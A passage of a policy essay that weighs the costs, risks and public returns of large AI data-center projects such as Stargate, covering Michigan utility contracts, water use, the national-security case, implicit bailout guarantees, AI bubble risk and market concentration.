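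The contracts are far stronger than the two-year agreements that Brennan and colleagues describe as typical. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025) lists these terms:

- The contract lasts at least 19 years, compared with five under DTE's standard terms.
- The data center pays for at least 80 percent of its contracted demand even if it uses less. The standard minimum is 50 to 60 percent.
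- If it closes early, it owes up to ten years of minimum payments.
- In a power emergency, DTE must cut the data center's supply before it cuts off other customers.

WXYZ reported that Dan Scripps, the commission's chair, said that even if AI proves to be a bubble, "customers are still protected". On paper, that is largely right. If the campus closed after five years, 14 years of the contract would remain, and the exit payment would cover up to ten of them.

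However, the protection depends on Oracle's ability to pay, because the commission accepted a guarantee from Oracle, the parent company, as security. Six weeks earlier, in a case about another utility's data center rates, the commission had refused to accept such guarantees as the normal form of security and required cash or a bank's letter of credit. A bank can still pay if Oracle is in financial trouble, which is when Oracle's own guarantee would be weakest.

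Opponents also question who would cover a shortfall. The commission's public summary describes DTE's responsibility for unrecovered costs as a condition of approval. But according to the environmental groups, the order only "cautions" DTE that it will bear those costs, and they doubt that this wording is enforceable. A separate condition requires the data center's payments to at least cover the cost of serving it, and DTE reworded that condition in its acceptance letter.

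Customers who buy electricity from other suppliers and pay DTE only for delivery appear to lose under DTE's own figures. Their delivery charges would go up, and they would get none of the savings on power generation.

### The fight over a hearing

The commission approved the contracts on December 18, 2025, seven weeks after DTE applied, without a contested hearing. It had held an online public hearing for comments, and Attorney General Dana Nessel counted more than 5,500 comments (*AG Nessel on the MPSC Approving DTE's Application*, Michigan Attorney General, 2025). But Nessel's office and other groups could not question DTE's witnesses or read the full contracts. Even the commission's staff could view the unredacted contracts and DTE's savings analysis only on a read-only website, where they could not run the calculations themselves.

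Michigan law allows the commission to skip a hearing if a change "will not result in an increase in the cost of service" to customers. The commission decided that the contracts met this test because the data center's payments would exceed the added costs. Relying on a 1997 court decision, it also held that contracts can qualify if they don't raise rates immediately, even if the utility will probably ask for an increase later. Opponents answer that the public record shows only cost increases, and that the evidence for the offsetting revenue is secret.

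Nessel appealed on April 17, 2026 (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Files Appeal of MPSC Approval*, 2026). In August, Nessel and the environmental groups filed their main arguments. Nessel asked the Court of Appeals to cancel the approval and send the contracts back for a full hearing (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval*, 2026). The court had combined the appeals but not yet ruled when Davidson (2026) reported on them that month. The commission's spokesman told Davidson that the commission had already considered and rejected these arguments, and DTE said it had followed the established process.

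The opponents have a better case on procedure than on cost. They have not shown that bills will rise overall, and DTE's savings may be real. But a hearing was the obvious way to test both points, and the commission allows about ten months for most major cases. Nessel has since raised similar objections to DTE's contracts for a Google data center in Van Buren Township, according to The Alpena News' *Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE’s Google data center contracts* (2026).

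### Gas power and rents in Texas and New Mexico

A data center that generates its own electricity puts less of its cost on other customers, but its neighbors get the pollution. At Abilene, Crusoe obtained state air permits for gas turbines with a capacity of about 360 megawatts, roughly 30 percent of the 1.2 gigawatts planned for the campus. The company describes them as backup power. The turbines reduce the risk that other customers will bear some of the campus's electricity costs, but the risk remains because the campus also uses the Texas grid.

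Oracle's plan to connect Project Jupiter to El Paso Electric, the subject of the county's breach notice, would bring that risk to New Mexico too. If the utility has to build for the campus, its regulators will face the same questions as Michigan regulators about minimum payments, financial security and early closure.

Rents in Abilene rose in 2026, while thousands of construction workers needed housing. This cost doesn't appear in any contract or tax agreement. Landlords gain from the higher rents, and tenants with no connection to the data center pay them. The pressure should ease when construction ends, but that will do little for tenants who have already had to move.

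### How much water the campuses use

People arguing about water often mix up the water that first fills a cooling system, the water a site uses each year and the water power plants use to generate the site's electricity.

The Abilene campus uses closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same water past the chips instead of letting it evaporate. The first fill takes about a million gallons for each of the eight buildings. After that, Oracle expects each building to need 12,000 gallons a year, or 96,000 for the campus, which is about as much as one American household uses. This forecast is for the cooling system and may leave out water for toilets, landscaping and the gas turbines.

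Project Jupiter's binding limit of 60,000 gallons a day would allow up to 22 million gallons a year, about as much as 200 households use. That is modest for a campus of its size, though it matters more in a desert county than it would in Michigan. In Saline Township, Related Digital says its closed-loop system will use about as much water as an ordinary office building. Residents there rely on private wells and also worry about contamination and runoff from hundreds of paved acres, which low water use for cooling would not address.

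The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, part of its toolkit for local campaigns, warns that one data center can consume as much water as a city of 50,000 people. That may be true of a large site with evaporative cooling, but it is a poor estimate of water use at these three campuses.

Generating the electricity can use far more water than the buildings do. A typical gas plant with cooling towers evaporates about 200 gallons for each megawatt-hour. If such plants supplied all of Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts all year, they would use about 2.1 billion gallons, more than 20,000 times Oracle's figure for the cooling system. The real amount should be much lower, because wind and solar power use almost no water and West Texas has a lot of both. Closed-loop cooling also tends to need more electricity than evaporative cooling, so extra water use at power plants elsewhere offsets some of the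 water saved on site.

### Protests, the Texas pause and AI Now's proposals

Abilene is a weaker example of local resistance than critics sometimes suggest. Only one person reportedly testified against the city's tax abatement, and complaints and demonstrations grew once the effects of construction were visible. In Doña Ana County and Saline Township, opponents organized before the vote. Their early opposition did not stop either project, but it left them better placed to challenge the process in court.

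Opponents have also had difficulty working through local politics. In Saline Township, one resident began a recall campaign against three board members, including Kelly Marion. Figueroa Nogueira (2026) reported in *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* that by August 2026 such campaigns across Michigan were struggling to reach the ballot. The companies have become more conciliatory. They pledged $10 million to a local recreation center, according to WXYZ's *Oracle OpenAI Barn data center breaks ground in Saline Township*. By late November, an Oracle co-chief executive said the industry had mishandled its dealings with communities.

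Texas went further than most states in August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott paused data center approvals. In September he extended the pause to environmental permits. The pause came too late to change much at Abilene, where several buildings were already finished or under construction. It also did not delay the Shackelford County gas plant for long, since the state approved the plant in November. The pause does not determine who pays for the grid, but Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, partly does by making large new users contribute to the cost of connecting them.

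The AI Now toolkit recommends that local governments restrict or prohibit data centers, reject those that don't fit local goals, and limit tax breaks. It also proposes special permits, zoning rules, and limits on noise, air pollution, and water and energy use. At the state level, it calls for moratoriums, stronger protection for ratepayers, and more openness about deals.

Saline Township's experience suggests that townships are better protected if they zone for data centers before a developer proposes one. A flat refusal failed there because the township had no industrial zone. If it had already set aside a suitable site and written strict conditions for data centers, the developer would have had a weaker claim of exclusionary zoning. Small townships rarely have the money or staff to prepare for a project that nobody has yet proposed, which is a good argument for state rules.

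Michigan may soon take that approach. Blitchok (2026), in *Oracle exec says tech industry mishandled Saline Township data center rollout*, reports that advocacy groups expect a statewide moratorium from Jocelyn Benson's administration. Benson's husband is a vice president at Related Companies, the parent of Saline's developer, and has said he would recuse himself from any of its projects that come before the state.

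## Does the national-security case shift risk to the public and power to a few firms?

Tax breaks and higher power bills are easier to defend if data centers protect the country. AI Now suspects that companies make the national-security argument mainly to win public support and avoid rules. Even if the country needs the data centers, that doesn't settle who should pay for or own them.

### How the China argument grew

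Brennan and colleagues trace talk of an AI race with China to the mid-2010s, when technology companies used it mostly to resist regulation. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Opponents of a federal data protection law and the 2022 antitrust bills also pointed to China.

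Brennan and colleagues call what followed "AI arms race 2.0." Under President Biden, officials also began to cite China as a reason for investment, subsidies and export controls, and the Trump administration has gone further. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and uses it to justify every request, from faster data center construction to looser copyright rules.

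Executives and officials have also cited the rivalry with China to justify opposite policies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites it in calling for tighter limits on chip exports. David Sacks, as White House AI czar, argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of security experts when the administration resumed some chip sales to China. This disagreement is a good reason to examine each request separately, though it doesn't show that the rivalry is imaginary.

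Brennan and colleagues find a precedent in the Strategic Computing Initiative, a military research program that the Reagan administration began in 1983, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The program cost the government about $1 billion. They call it "universally acknowledged as a failure" and note that it also relied on scaling up computing power and data.

The program missed its grandest goals, but it also paid for lasting work on parallel computers and speech recognition, so "universally" is too strong. It is a poor guide to whether scale works today, because computers then were far weaker. It is more useful as a warning about fear of a rival, since Japan's program also fell well short of its aims.

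In *The Great AI Grift*, Glickman, Kak and West (2026) add the example of computer chips. When American chipmakers lost ground to Japan in the 1980s, three successive administrations gave them subsidies, antitrust exemptions and favorable trade deals. They argue that weak antitrust enforcement then let Intel monopolize its field and stagnate. The full history is more mixed, since American chipmakers regained the world lead in the early 1990s, and Nvidia, which later overtook Intel, is also American. But Intel's decline shows that government favor does not guarantee that a national champion will stay competitive.

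### Why location and speed might matter

In an executive order on January 14, 2025, a week before Stargate's launch, President Biden argued that building AI infrastructure in the United States would help keep powerful AI systems away from adversaries and prevent the country from depending on foreign infrastructure for its own security work. A foreign government could seize the chips in a data center on its soil, cut off the power or help someone copy the models.

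Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND made a similar case in *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025). They projected that AI data centers worldwide could need 68 gigawatts by 2027. They warned that if the United States could not supply enough power, its companies might build abroad, which would weaken the American lead in computing and make theft more likely. RAND does not build data centers, but it has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic.

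Speed matters most if a small lead can grow. A country whose AI helps to develop better AI could pull further ahead, and the first country with a model that can find software flaws could repair its own systems before others attack them. If so, the harm from waiting three years for a power line could outweigh the price of building it.

The national-security case has become more persuasive since *Artificial Power* appeared. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that in 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, apparently because of the model's hacking abilities. Officials evidently thought control of a single model mattered to national security. The government can also make such a request more easily of a company under American law.

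The argument for speed depends partly on what China is doing. Transformer points out that China's main AI plan concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most tasks. Beijing also hasn't gathered its computing power into one national effort. This weakens the claim that China is racing to build AGI, but it has little effect on the case for keeping important data centers somewhere secure.

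OpenAI's conduct fits the argument about location less well. Its "Stargate UAE" project is a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. Brennan and colleagues also report that OpenAI has threatened to relocate if the government does not support it, so the company also uses the risk that worried the RAND researchers to bargain with the government.

Even if one fully accepts the security case, it supports public spending only on security that the market would not provide, which could include stronger protection against theft or computing capacity reserved for emergencies. If a company would have built the same campus in Texas anyway, subsidizing it adds nothing to the country's safety.

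### How an expected rescue lowers borrowing costs

If lenders expect the government to rescue a firm, they expect to lose less and will accept a lower interest rate, so the firm can benefit even if no rescue happens. Economists call this an implicit guarantee, because the government has promised nothing. Brennan and colleagues argue that AI firms are becoming "not just too big, but too strategically important, to fail".

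Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for a year. Lenders see a 10 percent chance that it will default, in which case they would lose 60 percent of their money. Their expected loss is

$10 billion × 10% × 60% = $600 million,

and the interest has to cover it. If they think the government would step in half the time, the expected loss falls to $300 million. The company can then save about $300 million in interest, although the government has spent nothing.

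Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, borrowed cheaply for decades because lenders expected the government to rescue them if they failed. Their securities carried a statement that the government did not guarantee them, but in 2008 the government took control of both companies and eventually put in about $190 billion. An official denial of a guarantee may therefore not convince lenders.

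Anton Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* applies the idea to OpenAI, arguing that an impression of being too big to fail "surely helps" the company secure deals and funding. This is plausible, though nobody has shown how much the impression lowers OpenAI's borrowing costs. But investors have been buying insurance against defaults on AI debt, which they would hardly need if they were sure of a rescue. Nvidia's credit support for the Ohio campus also suggests that lenders wanted a signed guarantee rather than the mere prospect of a rescue.

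### The backstop remark

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, came close to asking for an explicit guarantee. At a Wall Street Journal conference, she described financing from banks, private equity and a federal "backstop" or "guarantee", and confirmed when asked that this meant support for chip investment. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes her as wanting a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen".

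OpenAI retreated within about a day. Friar wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", and Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, according to No One's Happy's *The AI Bubble*. Sacks ruled out a federal bailout, writing that the country had at least five major companies building leading models and that "If one fails, others will take its place" (Stocktwits' *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*). OpenAI's request for a wider chip tax credit, made nine days earlier, remained in place.

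That same week, Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak argued in the Wall Street Journal that a rescue of AI companies had already begun. They said regulatory changes and public funds would protect the companies if private investors pulled back, according to AI Now Institute's *You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business*. The institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* later listed such measures, including tax credits, help with exports and a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft.

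The institute defines a bailout as support meant to prevent the recipient's "collapse", and most of these measures don't fit that definition. Microsoft was not close to collapse, and the loan went to the plant's owner. "Subsidy" is more accurate for much of the list, and it is a serious criticism even without the comparison to 2008.

Federal law requires agencies to estimate the cost of a loan guarantee and budget for it in advance. An implicit guarantee, where a rescue is expected but not promised, appears in no budget, so Congress never votes on it. But the government can decline to honor an implicit guarantee, which it can't do with a signed one.

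Sacks's argument that other companies would replace a failed one is reasonable if one company fails alone, but less so if the companies depend on one another. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that OpenAI had promised Oracle $300 billion, Microsoft $250 billion, Amazon $38 billion and the cloud company CoreWeave $22 billion. If OpenAI could not pay, all four would lose expected revenue at once.

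West also cited an estimate in Ramzanali's *After the AI Crash* (2026) that a crash could erase more than $20 trillion of household wealth. Ramzanali thanks West and Kak for comments, so the paper is not an independent check on their views. West says consumer spending would fall by about $35 billion for each $1 trillion drop in share values. At that rate, a $20 trillion loss would cut spending by $700 billion, or roughly 2 percent of the US economy.

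A fall on that scale would put great pressure on the government to act, but it could do so without rescuing AI companies. After the dot-com crash of 2000, the government let many technology and telecom firms go bankrupt. The rescues of 2008 centered on banks, whose failure would have cut off credit to the rest of the economy.

The public may therefore be more likely to end up paying through lenders. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, notes that private credit firms own many AI-related assets, and that many of their parent companies own life insurers. If one of those insurers failed, state guaranty funds would pay its policyholders, up to set limits. Other insurers finance these funds, and many states let those insurers recover part of the cost through lower taxes. The law guarantees this protection to policyholders, but it would not keep OpenAI in business.

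### Is AI a bubble?

*Artificial Power* stated in June 2025 that "this is a bubble" and that no profitable uses of AI existed or were "even on the horizon". The second claim is now wrong. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). The company made an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, about 3 percent of revenue, in the third.

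OpenAI is much further from profit. It had about $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). On that measure, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Customers want the product, but OpenAI has not shown that it can supply it at a profit.

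AI Now has partly updated its position. In June 2026, West acknowledged that revenues were "quickly growing" but argued that AI companies still sell their models below cost. West also pointed to Uber, which used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and struggled to connect the spending to useful features. Uber's spending is evidence of strong current demand, but its difficulty showing results gives AI companies reason to worry about renewals.

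The revenue figures do not refute the warning about debt. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, and Morgan Stanley forecast more than $500 billion of new AI debt that year. Separate legal entities hold some of this debt, so it doesn't appear on the technology companies' balance sheets. Anthropic had about $895 billion of future spending commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's commitments, which West put at over $1 trillion, equal 25 years of revenue at its own rate.

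These commitments run over many years, and both companies expect to keep growing. But the version of the bubble argument that matters for Stargate is that a company can fail because it promised to buy too much capacity, even if AI is useful and the company's product is profitable.

### Who controls the market?

AI Now's case about concentration concerns the whole supply chain, so counting AI labs can't settle it.

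| Part of the market | Strongest companies | Challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Nvidia | AMD; chips designed by Google, Amazon and others |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Oracle, CoreWeave, Crusoe |
| Leading models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Meta, xAI and makers of open-weight models |
| Access to users | Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta | OpenAI, through ChatGPT |

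AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), the second chapter of *Artificial Power*, describes how large companies use one advantage to gain another. They rent computing power to AI developers and sometimes invest in them, in which case part of the investment returns as cloud revenue. They can add AI to products people already use, such as Google's search engine or Microsoft's office software. They also have enough money to survive years of losses.

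Model developers still compete with one another. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which would be hard to explain if a cartel had divided up the market. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models by some months and limit what the leading developers can charge for older abilities.

A market with five competitors, the number Sacks mentioned, would still be concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. Five equal firms would score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and unequal shares would push the score higher. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, anything above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

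Stargate has added competition in cloud computing, so the claim that it "arguably cements monopoly dominance" is too strong there. The project brought in Crusoe as a major builder, made Oracle a stronger rival to the three big cloud companies and gave OpenAI an alternative to Microsoft. But Microsoft still owns about 26 percent of OpenAI, and AI Now Institute warns that new builders can remain dependent on the biggest companies, as CoreWeave did when it relied on Microsoft for much of its business. The monopoly claim is more plausible for chips, because Nvidia supplies, invests in or acts as guarantor for several of the companies involved.

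In response to DeepSeek, AI Now argues that the cloud companies gain whether computing power is scarce or cheap. If it is scarce, they control the supply. If models become more efficient, their costs fall and people use AI more. On the day DeepSeek's success drove Nvidia's shares down nearly 17 percent, shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

The second half of this argument depends on how much demand rises when costs fall. If the cost of a query halves and people make three times as many queries, total spending rises by 50 percent. If they make only 80 percent more, spending falls by 10 percent. Cheap models could also make customers less dependent on any one cloud, so efficiency does not guarantee that the same companies win.

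Security policy can concentrate power without any subsidy. If the government asks a company to limit access to its strongest model, as it did with Mythos, this reduces the number of people who can misuse the model, but also the number who can use or study it.

### What could the public get in return?

The government bought a 9.9 percent stake in Intel, 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, with money that Congress had set aside for chip subsidies. Unlike a plain grant, which would have earned the government nothing, the stake gains about $4.3 billion in value with each $10 rise in the share price.

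Chen objects that the government took no board seats and so gained little formal say over Intel's decisions. The government asked for somewhat more from MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company in which the Pentagon bought a 15 percent stake for $400 million. That company cannot buy back its own shares, which leaves more money for investment. The government can also attach conditions to its support without owning a stake. Biden's infrastructure order set clean-energy and security requirements for the use of federal land, but Trump revoked it in July 2025.

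Politicians have since discussed public stakes in the AI companies themselves. In June 2026, Trump planned to discuss public ownership with the companies and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a 50 percent stake, though no legal mechanism existed (Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). In July, OpenAI was reported to be possibly giving the government 5 percent, which would be worth $42.5 billion at a valuation of $850 billion (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). By October, Trump was still saying only "I might" about taking a stake (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

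Chen would use public ownership to change how companies behave, through options such as board seats, vetoes, worker representation, and labor or climate conditions. Chen also raises the possibility of running whole sectors as public utilities. Brennan and colleagues would instead reduce the companies' power by breaking up the largest firms, changing how investors fund start-ups, and paying for public technology that doesn't depend on big companies. West adds closer oversight of AI financing and a commitment from Congress to stop any bailout. Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (November 2026) urged Democrats to rule out a bailout under any circumstances.

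The government can provide public technology without building everything itself. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, faults an earlier proposal for treating government as good and industry as greedy. The Energy Department already pays contractors to run national laboratories and build their supercomputers, and Lockwood considers this model successful. The same model could give researchers an alternative to commercial clouds, though matching Stargate would take far more money than such programs usually receive.

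Shares are also an odd remedy for anyone who thinks AI is a bubble, because they lose value in a crash. They could strengthen the implicit guarantee, since a government that owns part of OpenAI has another reason to save it. Charging a fee for any guarantee would protect taxpayers better. In the borrowing example above, a fair fee for covering half the expected loss would be about $300 million a year. The government can also ask for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. It did so when it guaranteed loans to the carmaker Chrysler in 1980, and sold the warrants three years later for $311 million.

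None of this would automatically help the places that host the data centers. Abilene and Doña Ana County, which waived the local taxes, would get nothing from a federal stake in OpenAI unless Congress chose to share the proceeds.
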